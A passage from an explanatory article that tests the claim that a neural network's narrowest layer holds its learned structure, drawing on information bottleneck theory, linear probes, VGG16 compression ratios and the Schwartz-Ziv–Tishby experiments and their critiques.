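# Compression between neural network layers and where learned structure lies

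## The claim and the quantities needed to test it

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network gets from an input, such as a photograph, to an output, such as the label "cat". A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes the new list to the next layer. Even a fairly old image classifier produces millions of these numbers for a single photograph, so researchers have to choose where to look first.

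One proposal is to look first at the narrowest layer, where the network represents its input with the fewest numbers. According to this narrow-layer claim, only what matters for the answer will fit through that layer, so most of what the network learned about its decision should be there. The claim borrows some of its appeal from the information bottleneck, a theory that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999 and that Tishby later applied to deep networks. But that theory is about how much information a layer keeps, and whether layers with fewer units keep less information is an empirical question.

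### Layers and representations

In a fully connected layer, every output unit depends on every input value. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, write such a layer as

h_k = σ(W_k h_{k−1} + b_k)

Here h_{k−1} is the vector of values from the previous layer, W_k is a matrix of weights, b_k is a vector of offsets, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry separately. Tishby and Zaslavsky use the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Many image networks instead use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector h_k that layer k produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input.

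Training adjusts the weights and offsets in small steps until the outputs match the labels of the training examples. The designer chooses the number of units in each layer beforehand, and training does not change it, so the same layer is narrowest before and after training.

A convolutional layer is the usual choice for images. Its input is a stack of grids called channels. A colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue. A filter takes a small patch of K × K positions across all the input channels and outputs one number, then repeats this at the next position. A layer with C_out filters produces C_out new channels. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, use the fact that applying a layer's filters to a single patch gives exactly the convolution's output at that location. A convolution is in effect one small fully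 connected layer repeated across the image.

### The argument, and what it leaves out

In their textbook for physicists, *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences*, Dawid, Arnold and colleagues (2022) come close to the narrow-layer claim. They advise readers who want to interpret a network to concentrate on its bottlenecks, the layers with fewer neurons than their neighbours, because all the information relevant to the prediction has to flow through them. In one of their examples, a network received two observations of a particle moving in a central potential, each a position and a velocity, and had to determine whether both came from the same trajectory. When researchers fitted a polynomial to the bottleneck's output, the result was proportional to the particle's angular momentum, the conserved quantity a physicist would have used.

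That makes bottlenecks look useful, but Dawid and colleagues do not rank layers by how strongly they compress or claim that most of what a network learned is in its narrowest layer. That stronger claim is a hypothesis.

The argument also has a gap, because a property that all the layers share can't be a reason to prefer one of them. Everything the output uses must pass through the narrow layer, but in a network whose layers form a simple chain, it must also pass through every other layer, including the raw pixels, where nobody expects to find learned structure. Dawid and colleagues also call the output neuron a natural bottleneck in almost every network. Taken literally, then, the advice leads to the layer that contains the answer, which may reveal little about how the network reached it.

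Some networks don't meet the argument's starting condition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, examine ResNet-50, an image classifier whose residual layers compute x + r(x), adding a correction r(x) to the unchanged input x. As Spiridonov and colleagues describe, the correction in each block begins with a layer that reduces the number of channels and ends with a layer that expands it again. Information can therefore bypass many of the narrow layers in ResNet-50, and the sums, which all information does pass through, are wide.

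### Mutual information and the bottleneck objective

To say anything more exact, one needs a measure of information. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits that knowing one variable gives about the other. The formula, as in *Biology-inspired joint distribution neurons based on Hierarchical Correlation Reconstruction* (2024), is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

where the entropy H is the average number of bits it takes to specify an outcome.

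Take a data set of four equally likely pictures, two of cats and two of dogs. Specifying the picture X takes 2 bits and specifying the label Y takes 1. Specifying both takes only 2, because the picture determines the label. So I(X;Y) = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit. Suppose a layer T represents these pictures with on-off units. The table compares five things T might keep. Keeping the first takes two units, each of the next three takes one, and the last takes none.

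| What the layer T keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | I(X;T) − 3 × I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the four pictures it was | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| On for both cats, off for both dogs | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| On for one cat and one dog, off for the other two | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| On for one cat, off for the other three pictures | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.12 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layers in the second and third rows each have one unit and keep exactly one bit about the picture, but one holds all the information about the label and the other holds none. Neither a layer's width nor the amount it compresses determines whether it keeps the relevant information.

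The last column is the information bottleneck objective. The idea, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, put it, is that the best representation is maximally informative about Y while its mutual information with X is as small as possible. Formally, one looks for the T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β is a positive number that sets how many bits about the input a bit about the label is worth. The table uses β = 3, and the cat-or-dog layer wins. In this example it wins for any β above 1. Below 1, label information is not worth what it costs, and the best representation keeps nothing at all.

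In *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the "bottleneck" is the representation T, through which the information about Y passes, and T can have any number of units. Tishby and Zaslavsky favour compact architectures with few units per layer, but they want every layer to keep as much as possible about the label and as little as possible about the layer before it, and they give the narrowest layer no special role. The theory therefore supports looking for compression in a network, but it doesn't support singling out one layer because it has few units.

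One more result from information theory makes the gap in the narrow-layer argument precise. The data processing inequality applies to chains in which each variable depends only on the one before. It states that no step can add information about where the chain began: if X leads to T and T leads to Z, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;T). Tishby and Zaslavsky apply it to the label. For a layer h_j and any later layer h_i,

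I(X;Y) ≥ I(h_j;Y) ≥ I(h_i;Y) ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

where Ŷ is the network's prediction. Label information that one layer loses is gone for all the layers after it. A narrow layer can at best match the wider layers that feed it.

*Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) contains a related result for a network with one hidden layer. Information has to pass through that layer, so the information shared by the input, hidden layer and output must equal the information shared by the input and output. The derivation does not use the layer's width. The paper also divides the hidden units into a set that relays the information and a set that does not, so the output can rely on fewer units than the layer contains.

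### Linear probes

Information theory doesn't account for how hard something is to decode. Given the key, an encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw hexadecimal code for the same scene. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person on the savannah recognize the lion in time to escape.

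They measure the difference with a linear probe. A researcher freezes the trained network, records the representations h_k at one layer and trains a separate classifier to predict the label from them. The classifier has the form softmax(W h_k + b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. It can only draw flat boundaries between classes, so it succeeds when such boundaries can already separate the classes in that layer's representations.

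Probe accuracy can rise from layer to layer even though, by the data processing inequality, information about the label can only stay the same or fall. In ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio's probes misclassified 94% of validation images after the first residual block and 31% after the last, with an almost perfectly steady improvement in between. Part of the early error probably comes from the method, since the probes were given only each channel's average over the whole image, and early layers depend more on where things are. But the improvement is too large for this to explain all of it. These layers mostly make usable the information that was there from the start.

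However, a probe can also do well on an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio probed a small convolutional network for handwritten digits before training, its random layers reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Attributing a single layer's probe score to training therefore requires the untrained network as a baseline.

### Which layer of VGG16 is the narrow one?

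The claim also assumes that "the narrowest, most compressing layer" refers to one particular layer. VGG16 is a good network for checking this assumption. Simonyan and Zisserman designed it to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition (*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014). It is a plain chain of thirteen convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, followed by three fully connected layers, with no bypasses. Five max-pooling steps sit between groups of layers, and each keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring values in a channel.

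The nominal compression ratio is the number of values a layer takes as input divided by the number it outputs. For a convolution, Spiridonov and colleagues count the values per patch, which gives C_in × K² / C_out, where C_in and C_out are the numbers of input and output channels and K is the kernel width. The second convolution of VGG16 takes 3 × 3 positions in 64 channels, or 576 values, and outputs 64, for a ratio of 9. One can also count the values across all positions in the layer. For fully connected layers the two counts agree, because the whole input is one patch.

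| Step in VGG16 | Ratio per patch | Ratio for the whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution, 3 to 64 channels | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Three convolutions that double the channels | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Nine convolutions that keep the channels the same | 9 | 1 |
| Each of the five pooling steps | 4 | 4 |
| First fully connected layer, 25,088 to 4,096 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Second fully connected layer, 4,096 to 4,096 | 1 | 1 |
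| Output layer, 4,096 to 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Nine of the thirteen convolutions tie for the strongest compression when measured per patch, but none of the nine compresses when measured over the whole layer. Both measurements are correct, and they differ because neighbouring patches overlap. Nearly every input value appears in nine patches, so it can be preserved at any of nine filter positions. Over the whole layer, the strongest compression is the step from 25,088 values to 4,096.

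The narrowest layer is yet another layer, the output, with 1,000 units. Excluding the output would be reasonable, but then the two layers of 4,096 units tie for narrowest, and one of them doesn't compress. If width is measured in channels at each position instead, the narrowest layers are the first two convolutions, with 64 channels each.

According to the layer-by-layer listing in *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), the 25,088-to-4,096 layer also contains 102.8 million of VGG16's 138.4 million parameters, about 74%. That count comes from multiplying the layer's two widths and is the same in an untrained network, so it doesn't show where in the network learning occurred.

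A better argument for narrow layers is that they may hold no more relevant information than wide ones but have less room for anything else, so a larger share of what a researcher finds there should matter. This holds only if the layer has little spare room. A choice among 1,000 equally common classes amounts to just under 10 bits, while a layer of 4,096 units, with 32 bits for each value, has room for 131,072 bits. Width alone therefore does not force VGG16 to discard irrelevant information at that layer. If the network does discard it, training or the shape of the data must be responsible. The ratios have a similar weakness on the input side, since the values in a patch may vary together. Spiridonov and colleagues therefore prefer an "effective compression", which counts the directions in which a layer's input patches actually vary.

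### Four meanings of "carries learned structure"

The other half of the claim, that a layer carries the learned structure, is just as vague. It might mean that the layer contains information about the label. Mutual information with the label measures this, but if each layer is computed only from the one before it, the data processing inequality implies that no layer can have more of this information than the pixels, whatever the network learns.

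The claim that a layer holds learned structure might mean that the label is easy to read from that layer, which a linear probe measures. Probe scores tend to be higher at late layers, which are also narrower in any network that tapers towards its output, as VGG16 does at its end. A high probe score at a narrow late layer could therefore be due to the layer's position rather than its width.

A third possibility is that training produced the structure. Testing this requires comparing the trained layer with an untrained layer of the same shape, and the digit network shows how much an untrained layer can already do. Spiridonov and colleagues make this comparison by giving trained and random versions of a layer identical input patches.

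Finally, the claim might be that the network fails without the layer. Neither a probe nor a mutual information estimate can establish that, because a layer can contain information that later layers don't use. A researcher has to intervene, for example by resetting the layer's weights to their initial values and measuring how much accuracy drops.

The raw pixels of a photograph show how far these meanings can differ. The pixels contain all the label information, and the network can't work without them, but a linear probe recovers little of that information and training contributed nothing to them. For the narrow-layer claim to be useful in practice, a narrow layer would have to do well on the last three counts at once, and better than its wider neighbours, without having lost much of the label information.

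## The small tapering network that launched the theory

Tishby and Zaslavsky reported no experiments in their 2015 paper. They proposed plotting each layer T of a network on the information plane, with the bits it keeps about the input, I(X;T), on the horizontal axis and the bits it keeps about the label, I(T;Y), on the vertical axis. The input sits at the top right. Each later layer can only stay at the previous layer's position or move left, down or both, because of the data processing inequality. If a network discards only information that is irrelevant to the label, its layers move straight to the left.

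The theory also limits how many bits a layer can keep about Y for each number of bits it keeps about X, and the curve of these limits on the plot is the information bottleneck (IB) bound. Tishby and Zaslavsky wanted layers to lie close to it because of a result about learning from limited data. If a representation has K possible states and the training set has n examples, the label information measured on the training set can exceed the true value by an amount that grows at most like K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of labels. They put K at roughly 2^I(X;T), so each bit that a layer drops halves K, which improves the guarantee as much as quadrupling the training data. They concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data. The result doesn't quite support that, because it only limits the worst case, and a layer that compresses nothing may still generalise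 well.

As β in the bottleneck objective rises from zero, the best representation splits into more distinct states at certain critical values. Tishby and Zaslavsky conjectured that the best layers lie just past these splits. The splits depend only on how inputs and labels are distributed, so if they were right, the data determine how many layers a network needs and how much information each should keep. They saw no reason to believe that existing training methods would reach the best point, and hoped new methods would get closer.

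### Twelve inputs and 4,096 patterns

Two years later, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that ordinary training gets there by itself. Mutual information is hard to estimate in a realistic network, so they chose a task small enough to calculate it. The input consists of 12 binary values, which stand for 12 evenly spread points on a sphere. That gives 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, all equally likely. The label is 0 or 1, and the rule behind it ignores rotations of the sphere, which sort the patterns into 64 classes. The rule computes a number f(x) from the pattern, subtracts a threshold θ and turns the difference into a probability with a steep sigmoid ψ:

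p(y = 1 | x) = ψ(f(x) − θ)

The threshold makes the two labels about equally common. The sigmoid is so steep that the pattern almost determines the label, with I(X;Y) ≈ 0.99 bits.

The main network had fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. The final layer used a sigmoid, and the others used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 copies from different random starting weights, each on a different random 85% of the patterns. They used stochastic gradient descent, which bases each small change to the weights on a random batch of examples.

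Tanh outputs are real numbers, so at full precision two different patterns will almost never give a layer the same values. Every layer would then appear to keep all 12 bits, as Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) explain in *Information Bottleneck*. To measure I(X;T), Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby therefore divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into. The list of bin numbers is the layer's state. The trained network has no randomness, so the pattern fixes the state, and I(X;T) equals the entropy of the states. It is 12 bits if all 4,096 patterns lead to different states, 11 if they merge in pairs, and 1 if half lead to one state and half to another. For I(T;Y), Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby combined the same counts with the known rule. They counted all 4,096 patterns, including those left out of training, so I(T;Y) reflects how well a layer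 does on new data and not just on the training set.

### How much the widths force the network to discard

The input has 12 bits and the label about 1. The input patterns fall into 64 rotation classes, and a layer that recorded only the class of each pattern would keep all the label information in at most 6 bits. The exact figure is a little lower because the classes differ in size. For example, the pattern with every input off is a class of its own. At least half of the input's information is therefore irrelevant to the label, and a layer that accepts a small loss of label information could discard much more.

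Very little of this compression is unavoidable given the layer widths. Lorenzen and colleagues point out that a layer of d neurons with m bins per neuron has m^d possible states, so it can hold at most d × log₂ m bits. With 30 bins, the limit is 4.9 bits per neuron.

| Neurons in the layer | Width of the layer before ÷ width of this layer | Most bits the binned layer can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 58.9 |
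| 10 | 1.2 | 49.1 |
| 7 | 1.43 | 34.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 9.8 |

Every layer except the last, even the one with three neurons, has enough capacity to distinguish all 4,096 patterns, which takes 12 bits. The last layer's two neurons have 900 possible joint states, or about 9.8 bits. That is far more than the 64 classes require and almost ten times what is needed for the label.

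That figure may be too high. Lorenzen and colleagues describe the last layer as a softmax, whose two outputs add up to one, so the first determines the second. Such a layer has about 30 states, or 4.9 bits, still far more than the label's single bit. The limited number of states can therefore explain a loss of 2.2 bits, or about 7 with a softmax. If a layer ends up with close to 1 bit, training or the activation function must account for the rest of the loss.

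### Fitting, then compression

Before training, label information fell sharply from layer to layer, leaving little in the deeper layers. During the fitting phase, the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training set), the layers gained label information and so moved up the information plane. Then, over thousands of epochs, they moved left as I(X;T) fell, while label information mostly continued to rise. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this the compression phase and considered it their main result, since nothing in the training objective rewarded it. The 50 networks followed very similar paths and ended near the same points.

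When the training set contained only 5% of the patterns, about 200 of them, the layers lost a lot of label information during the compression phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed most of this overfitting to compression, which had simplified the representations but also removed relevant information.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues argued in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018) that whether a compression phase appears depends on the activation function. Schwartz-Ziv still maintained the two phases and the convergence to the bound in his 2021 thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*.

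### Noise as the proposed cause

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of the batches. Each batch gives a slightly different estimate of how the weights should change. Early in training the estimates largely agreed, and the weights moved steadily towards lower error. After about 350 epochs the error had levelled off, the average estimate had become much smaller than the scatter around it, and the weights began to wander. They called these two regimes drift and diffusion, and the switch between them happened as the layers turned left in the information plane.

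They argue that random wandering spreads the weights over all the settings that keep the training error low, which maximises the entropy of the weights under that constraint. This, they say, in turn maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer's state is known. Since I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) and H(X) is fixed, I(X;T) would have to fall.

The weak step in the argument is from the entropy of the weights to H(X|T). The entropy of the weights describes how widely the possible networks vary, while H(X|T) describes how many inputs a single network merges, so an increase in one doesn't obviously bring an increase in the other. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby left the rigorous analysis to other work, so the main evidence here is that two changes happened at the same time.

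They used the same idea to explain why deep networks train faster. If compression by diffusion takes a number of epochs that grows exponentially with the amount compressed, it pays to divide the work:

exp(ΔI₁ + … + ΔI_K) ≫ exp(ΔI₁) + … + exp(ΔI_K)

where ΔI_k is the amount that layer k compresses. With a diffusion constant of 1, one layer that has to lose 6 units needs e⁶ ≈ 403 epochs, while six layers that lose 1 unit each need 6e ≈ 16 in total. The experiments went in the same direction. With one hidden layer, the network still had poor label information after 10,000 epochs. With six, its output had all of it within 400.

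According to the theory, many gradual steps work best and a single abrupt one works worst, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow-layer claim. In the series of networks that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared, the one with a single hidden layer went straight from 12 neurons to 2, the steepest step of all, and it learned worst. It also had the fewest layers, so the steepness may not be the cause.

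### Close to the bound

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also reported that the trained layers lie on or very near the IB bound. They tested this with an equation that every optimal representation satisfies:

p(t|x) = (p(t)/Z) × exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

Here D measures the mismatch between the label probabilities for an input x and those for a state t, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. An optimal representation tends to send an input to states with similar label probabilities, and a larger β requires a closer match. For each trained layer, the researchers looked for the β at which the equation fitted best. The fit was good, and β decreased from layer to layer, so deeper layers lost more label information for the sake of compression.

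Closeness to the bound is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) worked out the bound for tasks in which the input fully determines the label. The bound rises in a straight line until the representation has as many bits as the label, then stays flat. Any layer that keeps all the information about the label lies on the flat part, however much irrelevant information it also keeps, and so does a copy of the input. The sloping part contains equally uninteresting solutions, such as a variable that equals the label some of the time and is 0 otherwise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby made their labels slightly random, but the input still carried 0.99 of the label's 1 bit, and Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that their caveats hold approximately in nearly deterministic cases. The early layers, which keep almost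 all the information in the input, would have been close to the bound whatever they had learned. Checking whether the layers fit the equation is a stricter test, although each layer was allowed its own β.

Such a small layer might also seem unable to reach the bound, because the standard theorem guarantees an optimal representation only when T may have one more state than X. Here that means 4,097 states, and the two-neuron layer has at most 900. The neural network result led Hirche and Winter (2020), in *An Alphabet-Size Bound for the Information Bottleneck Function*, to ask how few states a near-optimal representation needs. They proved that the number depends on the labels and the permitted error, not on the number of inputs.

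Their method merges inputs with similar label probabilities. If every input's label probabilities lie within ε of those chosen for its group, the attainable label information falls by at most

δ = 2ε log₂|Y| + (1 + 2ε) × h(2ε / (1 + 2ε))

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. In general, (2/ε)^|Y| groups are enough. For this network the general formula is no help: ε = 0.01 guarantees a loss of at most 0.16 bits but calls for 40,000 groups, almost ten times as many as there are patterns. The merging itself works far better. All the patterns in a rotation class have identical label probabilities, so merging them costs nothing (ε = 0), and the standard theorem applied to 64 classes requires only 65 states. Two neurons with 30 bins each have plenty.

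An optimal representation can fit in a narrow layer or in a wide layer that uses only 65 of its states. So few states are enough because of the structure of the task. According to *The Cardinality Bound on the Information Bottleneck Representations is Tight* (2023), for a wide family of distributions an exactly optimal representation needs more states than X itself has.

### Narrow or merely late?

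The shape of the network makes it a poor test of the narrow-layer claim, because the step from 3 to 2 neurons has the highest ratio in the table, leads to the narrowest layer and comes last. If the two-neuron layer is the most compressed, its width could be the reason, but its position is enough to explain it. By the data processing inequality, the last layer can keep no more information about X than any layer before it, even if every layer has ten neurons.

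Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby don't separate the effect of a layer's width from that of its position in the network. They report that compression is faster in the deeper layers, which they describe as "narrower and closer to the output". Their comparison of networks with one to six hidden layers can't separate the two effects either, because each added layer was two neurons narrower than the one before. They say that even wide layers compress eventually. Yet in the same experiment, the first hidden layer, with 12 neurons, stayed in the top right corner of the information plane and lost no information. This could be due to its width or to its being first.

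Another problem is that the narrowest layer was the network's output, which already contains the answer. When Saxe and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code, the two neurons at the end were the classification layer.

A better test would put the narrowest layer in the middle or make several layers equally wide. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, trained networks of both kinds, with hidden neurons that output only 0 or 1. Their hourglass networks narrow to as few as two neurons and then widen again, but the published results cover only the last hidden layer, not the narrow one. Another network ends with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. On two sets of small images, the later of these layers compressed less, losing a smaller share of its information during training than the earlier one. This is one small binary network,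 but the result goes against both simple explanations, that layers compress more because they are narrower or because they are deeper.

### Layers, not neurons

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby offer no support for reading a decision from the neurons of a narrow layer. They call the interpretation of a single neuron or weight "practically meaningless" because diffusion can end in an enormous number of different networks that perform about equally well. They also found very little correlation between the incoming weights of different neurons in the same layer.

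Mutual information does not measure how a layer's information is distributed among its neurons. For example, suppose a layer has two on-off neurons, a and b. Replacing b with a neuron that is on when exactly one of a and b is on changes what the second neuron responds to. But each pair of neurons can be computed from the other, so both layers occupy the same point in the information plane.

Calling the neurons "meaningless" goes too far. Training could have produced many other networks, so a neuron in one may have no counterpart in another, but it may still have a definite role in its own network that a researcher could discover by experiment. A layer's position in the information plane, even exactly on the bound, therefore doesn't show whether anyone could interpret its neurons.

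## The same experiment with other activations and estimators

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used tanh neurons and sorted the neurons' outputs into bins, and these two choices might have produced the compression phase on their own. Saxe and colleagues changed both in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*.

After reproducing the original result, they replaced tanh with ReLU in the hidden layers and left two sigmoid neurons at the output. ReLU has no upper limit, so they trained the network first, found the highest activity that any neuron had reached, and divided the range up to that value into 100 bins. The measured I(X;T) of the hidden layers now rose throughout training, and only the output layer showed a compression phase. The ReLU network still did well on test data.

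The researchers then trained a larger network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. After the 784 input pixels, its layers had 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 units. Instead of bins, they used an estimator that assumes a little random noise around each neuron's output. The tanh layers compressed, but the ReLU layers had no compression phase, even though the drop from 1,024 units to 20 is far steeper than any in the original network. Each result comes from a single training run.

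Two more activations fit the same pattern on the original task. Softsign levels off at both ends like tanh, but more gradually, and it compressed less. Softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, didn't compress at all.

### Gradient noise and accuracy on new data

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of the training batches. Saxe and colleagues removed that randomness by computing every update from the full training set, and the tanh layers still compressed strongly, so compression doesn't need random batches. They also found the switch from drift to diffusion in ReLU networks, which don't compress, so the switch isn't enough to cause compression.

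They also gave a simpler explanation for why training slows down during the compression phase. A saturated tanh neuron, one whose output is stuck near −1 or 1, barely responds to changes in its weights, so it passes back only a weak training signal.

To test the link with generalisation, they looked for networks that generalise without compressing, and for networks that compress without generalising. Some of these were linear networks, which have no activation function. For linear networks with normally distributed inputs, one can calculate I(X;T) exactly after assuming a fixed amount of noise. All four combinations occurred:

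| | Accurate on new data | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Tanh network, original training set | Tanh network, 30% of the patterns |
| Did not compress | ReLU network; a linear network | Another linear network |

Compression measured this way is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy on new data. It might still help where it occurs, and generalisation bounds address that possibility.

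### How a neuron's reading falls to one bit

Saxe and colleagues traced the difference between tanh and ReLU to a single neuron. Its input X follows a normal distribution with variance 1, its weight is w, and its output is tanh(wX). With the 30 bins of the original experiment, the measured information is again the entropy of the bins:

I(X;T) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the probability that the output lands in bin i. For four different weights, the formula gives:

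| Weight w | Inputs that land in the two end bins | Measured I(X;T), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost none | 2.6 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 |

With a small weight, the outputs fall into a few bins around zero. With a weight of 1, they spread over the whole range, and the reading comes close to its maximum of log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. With a very large weight, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, with about equal probability, so the reading approaches 1 bit.

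A network moves down this table as it trains. Weights usually start small, and tanh is almost linear near zero, so the weights have to grow before the network can compute a nonlinear function. With tanh, the measured information therefore rises to a peak and then falls. With ReLU, half of the inputs land in the bin at zero, but the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the measured information keeps rising.

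The same calculation shows one way that width does affect the measurement. If every neuron in a layer is saturated, each has two likely bins, so a layer of d neurons has at most 2^d likely states and its reading can be little more than d bits. For the three-neuron layer in the original network, saturation lowers the maximum reading from 14.7 bits to about 3. A wide layer can be just as saturated and still have a high reading. In the tanh network that Saxe and colleagues trained, the last three layers, which were also the narrowest, ended up saturated.

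The bins exist only in the measurement. The top bin runs from 0.933 to 1, so it contains both tanh(5) = 0.99991 and tanh(6) = 0.99999, but the next layer receives these as two different numbers. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins narrower towards −1 and 1, most layers of the same tanh network no longer showed compression. When they made the bins as fine as the computer's number format, the measured information in most layers stayed at 12 bits, enough to tell all 4,096 patterns apart. It dropped only in the last and smallest layers, near the end of training, where tanh came so close to its limits that the computer rounded different outputs to the same value.

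### Why the true value is constant or infinite

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains why 12 bits is the correct answer for the tanh network. Two different patterns give a neuron the same weighted sum only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, which has probability zero for randomly chosen weights. Tanh is strictly increasing, so different sums produce different outputs. I(X;T) therefore stays at 12 bits before, during and after training. This holds for the layer with two neurons as well as the layer with twelve, because even a single real-valued output can take a different value for every pattern.

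If the input is continuous, the true value of I(X;T) is generally infinite, because a noiseless neuron can pass on an unlimited number of digits. In either case, I(X;T) can't distinguish one layer from another or a trained network from an untrained one. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted real changes in the binned outputs, but not changes in mutual information.

ReLU is an exception because it turns all negative numbers into zero, so it can permanently merge different inputs. It can therefore destroy information, even though it showed no compression phase.

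In *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*, Alomrani (2021) also discusses invertible networks, which are designed so that one can recover the input from any layer. I(X;T) is therefore the same in every layer, whatever the weights. These networks have still matched the best results on real-world benchmarks, so good performance evidently doesn't require a layer that loses information.

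### Compression as clustering

To get a quantity that training can change, Goldfeld and colleagues put noise into the network itself. Each hidden neuron adds a small random number to its output, and the next layer receives the noisy value:

T_k = f_k(T_{k−1}) + Z_k

Here f_k is the layer's usual computation and Z_k is the noise. If two inputs have representations much closer together than the typical size of the noise, they are nearly indistinguishable to the next layer. With this noise, I(X;T) is finite and the data processing inequality holds. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy contrast this with binning and with noise added only for the measurement, because noise inside the network is tied to what the network learns.

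A little noise made almost no difference to performance. A convolutional network made about 50 errors on the MNIST validation images without noise, 50 with noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 51 with 0.1, but 86 with 0.2.

In a network with a single tanh neuron, I(X;T) first rises and then falls during training. The neuron receives one of four inputs, −3, −1, 1 or 3, and has to separate the 3 from the rest. At first its weight is zero and all four outputs coincide. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and I(X;T) reaches 2 bits when all four can be told apart. The outputs for −3, −1 and 1 then approach the lower limit of tanh and merge one after another, until the noise hides the differences between them. I(X;T) falls to 0.81 bits because the three inputs with the same label can no longer be distinguished by their outputs.

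Goldfeld and colleagues found the same thing in a noisy version of the original tanh network, which reached 97% accuracy on test data. In the three-neuron layer, I(X;T) rose while the representations spread out, then fell once they began to cluster, eventually in opposite corners of a cube. Each cluster consisted mostly of inputs with the same label, a tendency researchers study in larger classifiers as neural collapse.

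They then trained the network again with a penalty that pushed the weight matrices towards orthonormality, which kept most neurons from saturating. Both the clusters and the compression disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly, to 98%. Only the version that compressed began to overfit, which happened late in training.

Clustering can also occur without saturation. A purely linear version of the network compressed too, because several clusters formed and the layers projected the data into fewer dimensions. This network reached only 89% accuracy, so its compression didn't accompany better learning. Goldfeld and colleagues also found the link between clustering and compression in a network with three neurons in every layer, so the link doesn't require layers to get narrower.

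In these experiments the binned estimate rose and fell with the clustering, although its values differed from the mutual information. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had been measuring clustering. The thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, which takes the original theory's side, accepts the finding and says it clarifies the geometry of compression.

Binning is a poor measure of clustering in wide layers. In the noiseless MNIST network, Goldfeld and colleagues used two bins per neuron, and almost every image still had its own combination of bins, as expected when a layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ combinations. Yet the distances between representations showed that the fully connected layers had begun to separate the digits after one pass through the training data. A wide layer can therefore show no compression even when it is as strongly clustered as a narrow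 layer that would appear to compress.

### When the input determines the label

Kolchinsky and colleagues raised caveats that would remain even if I(X;T) were easy to measure. These caveats apply when each input has exactly one correct label, as in most image data sets. T contains only the label at the corner where the sloping part of the IB bound meets the flat part.

The representation at the corner is best for every β above 1, just as the cat-or-dog layer was. Changing β within that range therefore doesn't change how much the best representation compresses, although β is meant to control this. When Kolchinsky and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with different values of β, they found only three kinds of solution: one that compressed very little, one at the corner and one that kept no information. They could reach the points in between only by changing the objective to penalise the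 square of I(X;T).

Those in-between solutions also show that representations on the bound can be uninteresting. One network sorted the ten digits into three groups: the 1s, the 7s, and the other eight digits. A second run with the same settings produced different groups. The IB objective doesn't depend on which classes resemble each other, so for classes of equal size, merging border collies with teapots is as good as merging them with golden retrievers.

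Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that a network that makes no errors can't show the trade-off Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described, in which deeper layers compress more but retain less information about the labels.

The proof is short. If the network classifies every input correctly, one can work out the label from its last hidden layer, so that layer contains all H(Y) bits of label information. By the data processing inequality, every earlier layer contains at least as much. But no layer can contain more than H(Y), because that is all there is. So

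I(T₁;Y) = I(T₂;Y) = … = I(T_k;Y) = H(Y)

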